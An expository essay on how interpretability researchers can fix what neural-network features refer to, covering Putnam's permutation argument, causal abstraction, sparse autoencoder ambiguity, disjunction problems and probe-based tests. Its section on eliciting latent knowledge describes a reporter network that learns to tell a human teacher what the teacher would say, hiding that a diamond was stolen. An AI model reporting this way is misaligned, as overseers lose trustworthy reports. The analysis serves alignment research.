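*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to chatbots. It argues that a model's fluent English doesn't show that its words mean what ours do, and that we should base judgements of mutual understanding on a shared conceptual structure. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) compares engineers interpreting a network to Quine's linguist. Its example is an image classifier that learned to label snowy landscapes "wolf" because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow.

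The wolf and rabbit examples differ because a photograph can show a wolf without snow, but no photograph can show a rabbit without its undetached parts. However, an interpreter can look inside a network, whereas Quine's linguist could not look inside the speaker. If the network has features that respond to parts of things in general, and these are inactive whenever the "rabbit" feature is active, that seems to count against the label "undetached rabbit part". Quine could answer that "part" is also a label, which an interpreter can revise along with the others. But each revision makes the whole scheme more complicated, so this reply works only if simplicity is no guide to reference.

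### Permuting the referents

Hilary Putnam generalised the point by showing that one can change what nearly every word refers to without changing the truth value of any sentence. A world of three objects is enough to show why.

Let the objects be a bridge, a ferry and a tower. The language has one name, "Goldie", one predicate, "red", and the usual logical words. On the original interpretation, "Goldie" refers to the bridge, and "red" is true of the bridge and the ferry. Now let π be a permutation, a rule that moves each object to a different place in the scheme:

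$$\pi(\text{bridge}) = \text{tower}, \quad \pi(\text{tower}) = \text{ferry}, \quad \pi(\text{ferry}) = \text{bridge}$$

The new interpretation applies π to everything. "Goldie" now refers to π(bridge), which is the tower, and "red" is true of π(bridge) and π(ferry), which are the tower and the bridge.

| | Original | Permuted |
|---|---|---|
| "Goldie" refers to | the bridge | the tower |
| "Red" is true of | the bridge, the ferry | the tower, the bridge |
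| "Goldie is red" | true | true |
| "Everything is red" | false (the tower isn't) | false (the ferry isn't) |
| "Something other than Goldie is red" | true (the ferry is) | true (the bridge is) |

The same holds for every other sentence of the language. Because π never sends two objects to the same place, for any objects *a* and *b* and any set of objects *R*:

$$a \in R \leftrightarrow \pi(a) \in \pi(R) \qquad\text{and}\qquad a = b \leftrightarrow \pi(a) = \pi(b)$$

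So the simplest sentences, which apply the predicate to something or say that two things are identical, keep their truth values. Sentences built from these with "not", "and" and "or" keep theirs too, because their truth values depend only on those of their parts. If object *a* makes "something is such and such" true on the original interpretation, π(*a*) makes it true on the new one. The converse holds because every object is π of exactly one object. "Everything is such and such" means "it is not the case that something is not such and such", so the earlier steps cover it.

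The proof works for any number of objects, names, predicates and relations. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam constructed an interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to trees, yet "a cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible situation. So truths about what would have happened don't help fix reference either.

The natural objection is that cats, not cherries, cause people to say "cat". Putnam replied that "words refer to what causes their use" is just more theory, which the permuted interpretation also makes true by reinterpreting "cause" and "refer". Lewis answered, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), that an assignment must satisfy the constraints on reference, not just make the sentences stating them true. If causation does fix reference, an assignment that ignores causation is therefore wrong.

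Lewis seems to be right about this, and his answer limits what the permutation argument can show about networks. The "Golden Gate Bridge" latent responds to photographs, and anyone can see that they show the bridge and not a lighthouse, even if someone reassigns the label to a lighthouse and permutes everything else to match. The argument is strongest when an interpreter has only truth values, or only relations among features, and no independent access to the referents. Appeals to causation also face the disjunction problem, in which whatever causes an error becomes part of the content.

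Lewis's own solution relies on naturalness as well as causation. He held that some properties are more natural than others. Being green, for example, is more natural than being green until 2030 and blue afterwards. On his view, a word refers to the most natural of the candidates that fit how people use it. This rules out Putnam's cherries and probably favours rabbits over rabbit stages.

Lewis's naturalness criterion is harder to apply to features. His perfectly natural properties were the kind physics describes, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. "Sycophantic praise" would have a very long definition, and so would most of its rivals. The interpreter also needs to know which candidates are natural. People can judge this fairly well for animals and bridges, but there is less reason to trust their judgment about a pattern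 that only a model has picked up.

### A translator that fits its teacher

Engineers could run into Putnam's problem without meaning to. Suppose one network, the predictor, forecasts what will happen in a vault that contains a diamond. Its owners train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions in English. A human supplies the answers for training. Alignment researchers call the general task eliciting latent knowledge.

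Suppose the reporter has a dictionary that maps each English term to something in the predictor, and is honest in the narrow sense that it always gives the answer that is true according to that dictionary. Training then amounts to searching for a dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true.

Interpretations that make a reporter's answers true are easy to find. Logicians know how to construct one for any consistent set of first-order sentences. With a finite list of answers about a finite number of things, the predictor mainly needs enough distinguishable parts to stand in for those things. One interpretation might assign "diamond" to the predictor's diamond feature, while another assigns it to the egg feature and changes the other assignments so that the answers are still true. Logicians call truth on an interpretation "model-theoretic" truth. A reporter's answers can be true in this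 sense without revealing what the predictor has registered about the vault.

Training may even favour the scrambled dictionary. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the teacher answers "yes". If the predictor has registered the theft, the intended dictionary gives "no", which training treats as an error, so a dictionary that gives "yes" scores better. In the extreme case, the reporter predicts the teacher's answer and then constructs an interpretation that makes it true. Speakers of either language can correct a human translator's mistakes, but the reporter gets no such correction from the predictor.

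More answers from the teacher would rule out many scrambled dictionaries, because accidental correlations tend to break down as examples accumulate. But they wouldn't rule out a reporter that builds its dictionary to match whatever the teacher would say, because that dictionary would fit new answers as well as it fit the earlier ones.

One remedy is to train the reporter on the judgements of interpretability experts, who study the predictor's structure, and to follow each feature from when it first appears in training. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846, and an observer who knew only how people use the word today would have a harder time working out its referent. Similarly, developers who introduce pictures of cats at a known stage of training can look for a feature that starts responding to cats then. The teacher's answers don't contain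 this evidence. Collecting it would take a lot of work, a feature could change its role later, and the reporter would copy any mistakes the experts share.

### What causal abstraction requires

A scrambled dictionary can ignore how the predictor computes its forecasts. Causal abstraction is a theory of what it takes for a simple description to respect the computation. It compares a network *N* with a simpler program *P*. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the program. Another, ω, translates interventions, meaning changes that an experimenter makes to the network, into changes to the program. The program is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers:

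$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(P_{\omega(i)})$$

Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same state as making the corresponding change to the program and running the program.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of items, and the question is whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or both differ. A natural program has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair does, and it answers "yes" if the two variables agree. A small hand-built network can do the same. Its first two hidden neurons are

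$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

The values h₁ and h₂ are both zero if the first two inputs match, and exactly one is positive if they differ. So "the first pair matches" corresponds to h₁ = h₂.

An experimenter can test this correspondence with an interchange intervention, which copies activations from one run into another. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". The experimenter then replaces h₁ and h₂ with their values from a run in which the first pair was 1, 0. The corresponding change in the program sets the first variable to "differs", so both pairs differ and the answer becomes "yes". The network passes this test if its answer also changes to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the program give the same answer.

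*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation alone doesn't locate a variable in the network. A *constructive* abstraction does this by dividing the neurons into separate groups, one for each variable and one for the neurons left over. Trained networks usually spread each variable over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible change of coordinates such as a rotation, and then look for separate groups among the new coordinates.

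This is a far stricter test than making sentences come out true, but it still doesn't guarantee a single answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a fixed network and a fixed program can still be aligned in more than one way.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations one network can have, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can do this in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. A neuron labelled "at least one input is 1" in the first explanation would need a different label in the second.

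The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. The team first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with its activations. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate programs and searching for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each program.

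As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The team suggests that preferring the simplest explanation won't help much, because it is hard to see why one extra node should make an explanation false. Sparsity also didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

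These figures probably exaggerate the problem for larger models. Apart from the noise the team added, XOR has only four possible inputs, so each neuron's behaviour is consistent with many logic gates. When the team trained a network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Some of the competing explanations are also compatible. If a network computes the same thing in two places, both locations are correct. But the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 valid circuits, so more realistic data doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. Nobody has done a comparable count for a language model, because the search would be too large to run.

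### When almost any algorithm fits

Méloux and colleagues allowed only simple correspondences between neurons and gates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets these conditions:

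- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output results from some set of activations.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers interventions that use values from actual runs or from earlier swaps, as researchers' interventions normally do. Roughly, the result holds because the activations identify the input. A complicated enough map can recover the input, calculate what the algorithm's variables would be, and store each one in its own coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The network doesn't need to contain anything that resembles the algorithm, because the map supplies the algorithm.

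The second and third conditions are idealisations. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a newly initialised language model if its numbers have unlimited precision, and they acknowledge that the third can fail. Their experiments suggest that the fifth isn't needed in practice. The task was to name the recipient in a sentence where one of two people gives something to the other. They trained flexible alignment maps on models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The maps reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy even when the models had random weights and could not do the task, so a high score can evidently reflect the map more than the model.

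However, one of the three algorithms the team tried on the task with two pairs simply copies the first item, and the maps' accuracy for it stayed at about 50 per cent. The team attributes this to the maps' limited capacity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* says that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the required maps, which is true of this algorithm but not of the other two. The paper also connects the theorem with an older debate, in which Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that on a loose enough notion of implementation, ordinary physical objects implement programs that nobody would credit them with running.

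One response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, though these would miss information that some networks store in non-linear ways. With linear maps, the largest Pythia model in the experiment scored well only as it learned the task, which is what a good test should show. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled the same argument about probes, where a powerful probe may learn the task by itself and a weak one may miss information that is there.

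*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that the combination behaves like the variable a researcher was looking for. In one of its tasks, a somewhat more flexible map found a pathway by which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Such a result doesn't show that the network lacks a proper variable for number, since the network might represent number non-linearly.

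Testing the map on new cases seems a better safeguard than limiting its form. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that even a contrived map gives an experimenter control over one fixed behaviour, but argues that explanations should also predict new behaviour. If a child who has compared shapes and faces has a variable for sameness, the child should also manage to compare arrows. A map that relies on recognising old inputs gives no reason to expect success on new ones. If two maps both extend to every new case, the test can't show which is correct.

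### Two readings of one activation vector

Sparse autoencoders avoid some of these choices because they don't start from a hypothesis about the algorithm. They have a uniqueness problem of their own. Suppose that the activations have only two dimensions and that an SAE's dictionary contains three latents, with these decoder vectors, each of length 1:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = (0, 1), \qquad \mathbf{d}_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(-1, 1)$$

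The activation vector (1, 1) then has two exact descriptions:

$$(1, 1) = \mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 = 2\,\mathbf{d}_1 + \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{d}_3$$

Two descriptions of the same network state can each use two latents and have no reconstruction error. If the latents have labels, one description might read "bridge and fog" and the other "bridge and toll".

An SAE's encoder gives only one of these descriptions, but a different encoder for the same dictionary might give the other. The loss function set out earlier distinguishes them because it penalises total activity, which is 2 for the first description and about 3.4 for the second. But SAE designers use total activity largely as a substitute for the number of active latents, which is hard to minimise by small adjustments. It isn't obvious why lower total activity would be evidence about what the network represents.

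Something like this happens in a public SAE for Google's open model Gemma 2, which contains three latents that roughly satisfy **d**₃ = **d**₂ − 0.01**d**₁. The automatic labels describe an activation vector entirely in terms of symbols when it is written using the first and second latents, but they also mention the expression of inability when the same vector is written using the first and third. However, the coefficient is so small that the second and third directions should be almost the same, so the conflict may come as much from poor labelling as from the dictionary.

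Another way to break the tie is to choose the description that takes the fewest bits to write down, given how often each latent takes each value. An unusually strong activation needs more bits, so this criterion generally picks out one description. Sparsity and brevity can also favour different dictionaries. Suppose a network represents shapes in three colours and three forms. A dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each form, and use two at a time, or it could have nine, one for each combination, and use one at a time. The nine-latent dictionary is sparser, but the six latents are closer to how most people would describe the shapes, and perhaps to how the network handles them.

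### What more data would settle

More data can rule out a rival label if we can find an input or intervention for which the two labels predict different results. This is true of wolves and snow, of maps that depend on particular names, and probably of many of the gate assignments in the XOR network. A reporter fitted to a mistaken teacher is harder to detect, because more answers from the same teacher wouldn't reveal the problem. A few cases in which someone knows that the teacher is wrong might.

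No amount of data would let us choose between Zermelo's and von Neumann's definitions of the numbers, or show from truth values alone that a permuted interpretation is wrong, because the alternatives are constructed to fit all of that data equally well. We can measure how often each latent of an SAE is active, but we can't determine from data whether to judge descriptions by the number of latents, their total activity or the number of bits.

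A pluralist would say that two descriptions may both be correct when no evidence could decide between them. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we might require only that explanations of networks let us predict and control behaviour, and stop expecting a unique explanation.

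An interpreter loses little by leaving the choice between two labels open if the same activations would be mistakes under both. For example, a feature that becomes active on a hare is wrong whether its label is "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". The choice matters more between "the diamond is in the vault" and "the teacher would say that the diamond is in the vault". Both fit the same training record, but if a thief takes the diamond and puts up a picture that fools the teacher, an active feature is wrong under the first label and right under the second. To tell which label is correct, someone has to find out where the diamond is without relying on the teacher or the predictor.

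## Correlation as a theory of content, and the problem of error

According to the informational theory of content, a feature represents whatever it carries information about, in basically the way that smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature. On the closely related causal theory, a feature represents whatever reliably causes it to become active. Either theory would rule out Putnam's permuted interpretations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something means carrying information about it, there is no special barrier to language models representing the world.

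The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current interest in causal theories partly to dissatisfaction with the older view that representations resemble what they represent. Representation, unlike resemblance, usually runs in only one direction. Horses don't represent the word "horse", for example, even though the word represents them.

### How much a feature tells us

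Mutual information measures how much we learn about one thing by observing another. Let Z be whether an image has some property, such as showing a horse, and let F be whether the feature is active. Then:

$$I(Z;F) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid F), \qquad H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

H(Z) is our initial uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | F) is the average uncertainty that remains after we check the feature. We measure both in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

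Suppose we have 1,000 images. A hundred show horses, five show cows at night and 895 show neither. The feature is active on all the horses and all the cows at night, and on nothing else.

Before checking the feature, our uncertainty about whether an image shows a horse is about 0.469 bits. If the feature is inactive, the image certainly doesn't show one. If it is active, the image shows a horse in 100 cases out of 105, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.276 bits. So the feature carries

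$$0.469 - (0.105 \times 0.276) - (0.895 \times 0) \approx 0.44 \text{ bits}$$

about "horse". Our initial uncertainty about "horse or cow at night" is about 0.485 bits, and checking the feature removes all of it, so the feature carries 0.485 bits about that property. The disjunctive property starts with slightly more uncertainty because it is slightly more common, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. The feature removes about 94 per cent of our uncertainty about horses and 100 per cent of our uncertainty about horses or cows at night.

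No label could score higher than 0.485 bits here, because the information F carries can't exceed its own uncertainty, H(F). A label that matches the activations exactly always reaches this maximum, so an interpreter who chooses labels by mutual information will prefer one under which the feature never errs. The label "neither a horse nor a cow at night" also scores 0.485 bits, since knowing when a property is absent is the same as knowing when it is present. The causal theory does better here, because horses activate the feature and empty fields don't. Mutual information is also symmetric, like resemblance, so an informational theory needs something more to explain why the feature represents the horse rather than the other way around.

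### Probes as measurements of information

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes training a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a network's activations and a property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the fact that a probe's average loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activations are known. Subtracting the loss from the initial uncertainty therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. If a probe for horses had a loss of 0.1 bits on the images above, the activations would carry at least 0.369 bits about horses.

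According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), much probing research makes the strong assumption that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, came close to making this a definition. On his account, a group of neurons denotes a property if a second model can predict the property from those neurons well enough to pass some threshold, so one group can denote several properties.

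Allen trained a network to choose which chess piece to move, and then trained other models to read facts about the position from the network's activations. A linear model could tell whether White was ahead in material with 77 per cent accuracy, which Allen considered high. But White was ahead in 76 per cent of the positions, so a model that always answered "yes" would have done almost as well. More complicated models reached 81 per cent. Mutual information avoids this mistake because it measures the improvement over what we could have guessed without the activations, but it doesn't solve the problem of error in the cow example.

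### The disjunction problem

Most people would say that the feature in the example represents horses and makes five mistakes. But if it represents horses or cows at night, it makes none, because cows at night are part of what it represents. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Whenever something new activates the feature by mistake, the informational theory seems to imply that the feature represents that thing too. If a donkey in fog also activates the feature, then the feature represents horses, cows at night or donkeys in fog, and its response to the donkey is not a mistake.

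Fred Dretske, who developed the best-known informational theory, used a stricter notion than mutual information. On his account, a signal carries the information that a horse is present only if, given the signal, the probability of a horse is 1, so nothing can carry that information when there is no horse. If representing were just carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. The feature above wouldn't carry the information even when a horse is present, because the probability of a horse given that the feature is active is only 100 in 105. We could instead say that a feature represents any property about which it carries enough information. That would allow error, but "horse" and "horse or cow at night" would both qualify.

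Dretske suggested in 1981 that a word's meaning depends only on what it correlates with during the learning period. While a child is learning the word "horse", a teacher makes sure that the child uses it only for horses. After the lessons, the word has its meaning, and the child can misapply it to a cow. Fodor replied that learning has no clear end, and that a cow at night would have fooled the child during the lessons too, if one had walked past. A network's learning has a clearer end, because developers stop changing the weights. But a cow at night might well have activated the feature during training, so the learning period doesn't obviously favour "horse" over "horse or cow at night".

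To exclude errors by counting only what activates the feature in good conditions, we would first need to know what the feature represents, because that determines which conditions are good. Daylight, for example, is good for recognising horses but bad for recognising stars.

We also can't just forbid disjunctive labels. Some neurons respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it would be odd to call such a neuron a cat detector that often misfires on cars. A good theory of content should allow that some features represent a mixture of things, while others represent one thing and sometimes misrepresent it. But the record of what activates a feature may look much the same in both cases.

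### The horse or the horse-shaped patch

Even a feature that never confused horses with anything else would have more than one cause. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give the example of someone seeing a dog. The dog reflects light, which forms an image on the retina, which produces activity in the brain. Philosophers call the dog the distal cause and the image on the retina a proximal cause. It is unclear why the brain activity should represent the dog rather than something nearer in the chain.

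For a network that classifies photographs, the nearest cause is a patch of pixels. A horse can affect the feature only by affecting the pixels, and it follows from a theorem of information theory that

$$I(\text{horse};F) \le I(\text{pixels};F)$$

An image model's feature can't carry more information about a horse than about the pixels, and it usually carries less, since a toy or a painting can also produce a horse-shaped patch. An interpreter who maximises mutual information will therefore tend to choose labels that describe the input. With a language model, the causal chain usually runs from an object, such as a bridge, through somebody's writing to the tokens, which are the proximal cause.

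Dretske answered this in a 1986 paper on misrepresentation by looking at states with more than one kind of proximal cause. The sentences in different languages and the photographs that activate the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent look nothing like each other, and the bridge is an obvious thing they have in common. That is a fairly good reason to think the latent isn't about any particular string of characters, but it might still represent a long disjunction of strings and pixel patterns, or the concept of the bridge.

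### Santa Claus

People can think about things that don't exist, and a language model presumably has features that respond to mentions of Santa Claus. But no feature can carry information about whether Santa Claus is on the roof, because the answer is always no. In the formula, H(Z) is zero, so every feature carries zero bits about it. The same is true of anything that holds in every case, such as 17 being prime. A feature can carry information about whether a text mentions Santa Claus, or whether a list contains a prime number, but the informational theory then implies that the feature refers to a fact about the text or list, not to Santa Claus or the number.

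One could say that the referent is the cultural idea of Santa Claus, which exists and affects what people write. This explains why it is a mistake to describe him as green and fond of deserts. But it fits adults better than children, because a child who expects Santa Claus to come down the chimney is not expecting a cultural idea.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was to ask which causal connections depend on which others. Cows at night activate the feature only because horses do, he would say, since the cows activate it by looking like horses. If horses stopped activating the feature, cows at night would stop too. But if cows at night stopped activating it, for instance because the network got better at seeing in the dark, horses would carry on as before. The connection with cows depends on the connection with horses, and not the other way round. Roughly, then, a feature represents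 horses if:

1. there is a lawful connection by which horses activate it, and
2. anything else that activates it does so only because horses do, while the connection with horses doesn't depend on those other connections.

This handles the five cows well. It also explains why some disjunctive labels are right. If the connection with cat faces would survive the loss of the connection with cars, and vice versa, then neither depends on the other, so neither is a mistake.

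The theory can even allow for representations of unicorns, since there can be a law about what unicorns would cause if there were any. Santa Claus is harder because he is supposed to be a particular person, not a kind of thing.

The main difficulty is to say what makes one connection depend on another. Engineers could try Fodor's test on a real feature by altering the network, but there are many ways to stop a feature from responding to horses. If they retrained the network to ignore anything with a horse's outline, cows would probably stop activating the feature too. If they retrained it to ignore horses in daylight but still respond to dark shapes with four legs, cows would still activate it. To get the intended result, they would have to choose the change that stops the feature from representing horses, but the purpose of the test was to find out what the feature represents.

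Proximal causes are also a problem. Horses activate an image classifier's feature only by way of horse-shaped patches. If the patches stopped activating it, horses would stop too, but if horses evolved a different shape, the old patches would still activate it. By this test, the feature seems to refer to the patches rather than to horses. Fodor answered, much as Dretske had, that horses can make us think of horses in endless ways, such as by neighing or leaving hoofprints, so our thoughts of horses don't depend on any single proximal pattern. That is plausible for people, but less so for a network whose only input is photographs.

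Frances Egan, a philosopher commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, thinks neither informational theories nor theories based on function pick out content as fine-grained as we think mental representations have. Her scepticism about informational theories seems justified, at least for the forms considered so far.

### Misrepresentation as a problem for interpretability

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (johnswentworth and Petersen, 2025) presents the disjunction problem to interpretability researchers through a dialogue between an alignment researcher and a philosopher. In one example, a neuron responds to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to pictures of an impersonator. We want to say that the neuron misrepresents the impersonator as Berry, but its correlation with "Halle Berry or an impersonator" is just as real as its correlation with Berry.

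They argue that most current methods look for correlations and so can go wrong when a feature is activated by mistake. Suppose an image generator has a feature that represents horses, and a cow at night sometimes activates it by mistake. An interpreter looking for a feature that is active if and only if horses are present will overlook this one, or will decide that it represents several unrelated things, although the network has made an error. They suggest that a feature's function could provide a standard for what counts as an error, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood even when it stops.

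Language models make the problem worse. If a model writes that the earth is flat, we can call this an error by our standards. But training rewarded the model for predicting text, and some people do write that the earth is flat, so by that standard the model may have done well.

One reply in the comments on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* is that an error shows up in the predictions a feature leads to. Suppose someone shines a torch on the animal. If the active feature led the system to predict a brown coat and a mane, and the torch reveals a cow, the system was wrong. If the system gave equal odds to brown fur and to black and white patches, "horse or cow at night" may be the right label for the feature.

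This is the most useful reply because it gives the two labels different, testable consequences. For example, a researcher could hide part of a dark photograph and see which animal an image generator draws in the gap. The reply works less well for a language model, which predicts words. If a farmer has mistaken a cow for a horse and is describing the scene, "horse" is the correct prediction. We would then need to separate the model's prediction of what the farmer will write from what, if anything, it registers about the animal.

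Another commenter argues that the interpreter considered too few labels. On this view, the feature represents things that look like a horse at night, and a cow at night does look like one, so the network hasn't made a mistake. This correction is often sensible, and interpreters should consider labels for appearances as well as objects. But if we always choose labels for appearances, no feature will ever misrepresent anything, and we lose a natural explanation of why the network goes on to draw a mane.

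A stray activation may also come from the researchers' tools. An SAE latent for cats might activate on raccoons because of how the SAE was set up, even though the network itself distinguishes the two. Or an early part of the network might confuse them and a later part might correct the mistake. Another commenter doubts that training puts any pressure on individual components to represent tidy categories. A network could recognise objects well by combining many features that each respond to an odd mixture, such as horses, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas. In that case the disjunctive labels would be correct, and an interpreter who labelled such a feature "horse" would wrongly count its responses to submarines as errors.

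### Harding's tests

Harding takes conditions that many philosophers place on representation and turns each into an experiment. She presents the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition.

| Criterion | What the researcher does | What counts in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Trains a probe to predict the property from the activations | The probe does well on new inputs |
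| Use | Alters the activations so that probes become less certain about the property | The network's output gets worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation | Takes an input on which the network fails, and moves the probes' predictions towards the truth | The output improves in the expected way |

The probes in the last two tests stand in for the later layers of the network, which read the activations in some way that we don't know. The researcher should therefore use several successful probes, and only ones that resemble how the later layers might plausibly work. If *g* is such a probe, **h** the original activations and *a*(**h**) the altered ones, the test for use requires that

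$$H(g(a(\mathbf{h}))) > H(g(\mathbf{h}))$$

so that the probe is less certain after the change. The test for misrepresentation requires that the probe's prediction move closer to the true answer. In both tests, probes for every *other* property should give nearly the same predictions as before. Harding calls this the control condition, and without it we couldn't tell which lost or altered piece of information had affected the output.

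The phrase "in the expected way" also matters. Suppose a model completes "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If we remove information about whether the subject is singular and the two probabilities become equal, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead gives 99 per cent to "was" and 1 per cent to "were", we have disturbed something else.

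Harding illustrates misrepresentation with BERT, an early language model, used to label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher alters the activations so that the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT is then more likely to label the sentence grammatical, this supports the explanation.

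Her tests can also help us choose between the labels "horse" and "horse or cow at night". Both labels pass the test for information. The test for use will hardly separate them, because they agree on 995 of the 1,000 images, and a change that makes probes uncertain about one will probably make them uncertain about the other. But suppose the network writes captions and describes a cow at night as "a horse". If we correct the activations for "horse" and the caption changes to "a cow", that is evidence that the feature had misrepresented the cow, which it could not have done if it meant "horse or cow at night".

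This result depends on what counts as a good caption. If the network's task were to raise an alarm whenever a large animal entered a field at night, its activity on the cow would be a success. Harding stipulates the task, partly to avoid the question of whether networks represent the world independently of anyone's interpretation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this for her purposes but argues that a general account of representation should avoid stipulating the task. The researcher also has to know the true answer to move the probes towards it. That is easy for horses and parts of speech, but not for a pattern that only the network has picked up.

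*Representation in large language models* also drops the requirement that misrepresentation be possible, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the requirement redundant for its purposes. Dropping it makes it harder to say *what* a feature represents, because in the example with the captions, the error distinguished "horse" from its rival. We may still be able to recognise that something is a representation without observing an error.

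### Why removing information doesn't separate rival labels

One popular way to test whether a network uses a property is iterative null-space projection. The researcher trains a linear probe for the property and then removes the part of the activations that the probe reads. What remains lies in the probe's null space, where, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the probe always gives the same prediction. The researcher repeats both steps on what remains, with a new probe each time, until linear probes can no longer find the property. If the network then does worse, it was apparently using the property.

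Harding objects that nothing ensures that the other properties stay the same. Suppose that a probe for horses uses the weights (1, 0), a probe for grass uses the weights (0.6, 0.8), and a positive score means "yes". The activations (5, −2) get a "yes" from both probes, with scores of 5 for horses and 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 for grass. Removing the component along the horse probe's direction leaves (0, −2). This reduces the horse score to 0, but it also reduces the grass score to −1.6, which changes that answer to "no". If the caption gets worse, we can't tell whether the network needed the information about the horse or the grass.

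This can happen whenever the directions for two properties aren't perpendicular, and they can't all be perpendicular if there are more properties than dimensions. The method also removes more than Harding's test requires, since it makes the probe completely uncertain when a small increase in uncertainty would be enough. And it may remove too little, because non-linear probes can sometimes still find the property afterwards. Williams and colleagues read Harding as showing that the method fails to distinguish a researcher's proposed content from confounding alternatives, though Harding herself thinks it still gives coarse-grained evidence about what a network uses.

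Swapping in activations from another input has a weakness, although it looks more precise. If we replace the activations for a cow with those for a horse, we assume that the network represented the horse correctly, which is part of what we wanted to find out.

Harding proposes adjusting the activations in small steps, with a penalty for any change in what the probes for rival properties predict. The interpreter must first think of the rivals, and a network may use properties that nobody has named. If two properties go together so closely that no intervention can change one without the other, she allows that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. An interpreter whose images included no cows at night might conclude this too early about "horse" and "horse or cow at night", when they could still distinguish the two with a few photographs of cows at night.

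## Function, training history and inherited reference

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. This is usually explained by history, in that animals have hearts today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Teleosemantics extends this idea to representation, holding that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, or of guiding action towards, and that natural selection or learning gave it this function.

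A standard example is a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that we can call this a mistake because the frog's eyes, brain and tongue have the function of catching flies. Specks activate the frog's detector much as flies do, so an informational theory implies that the detector represents flies or specks, which is known as the disjunction problem. But eating specks never helped a frog survive, so specks don't help explain why frogs have the detector.

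### Producers and users

One part of a system produces a representation and another part uses it. In a network, earlier layers produce a feature's activity and later layers respond to it. Teleosemantic theories differ on whether the producer or the user determines what a representation stands for.

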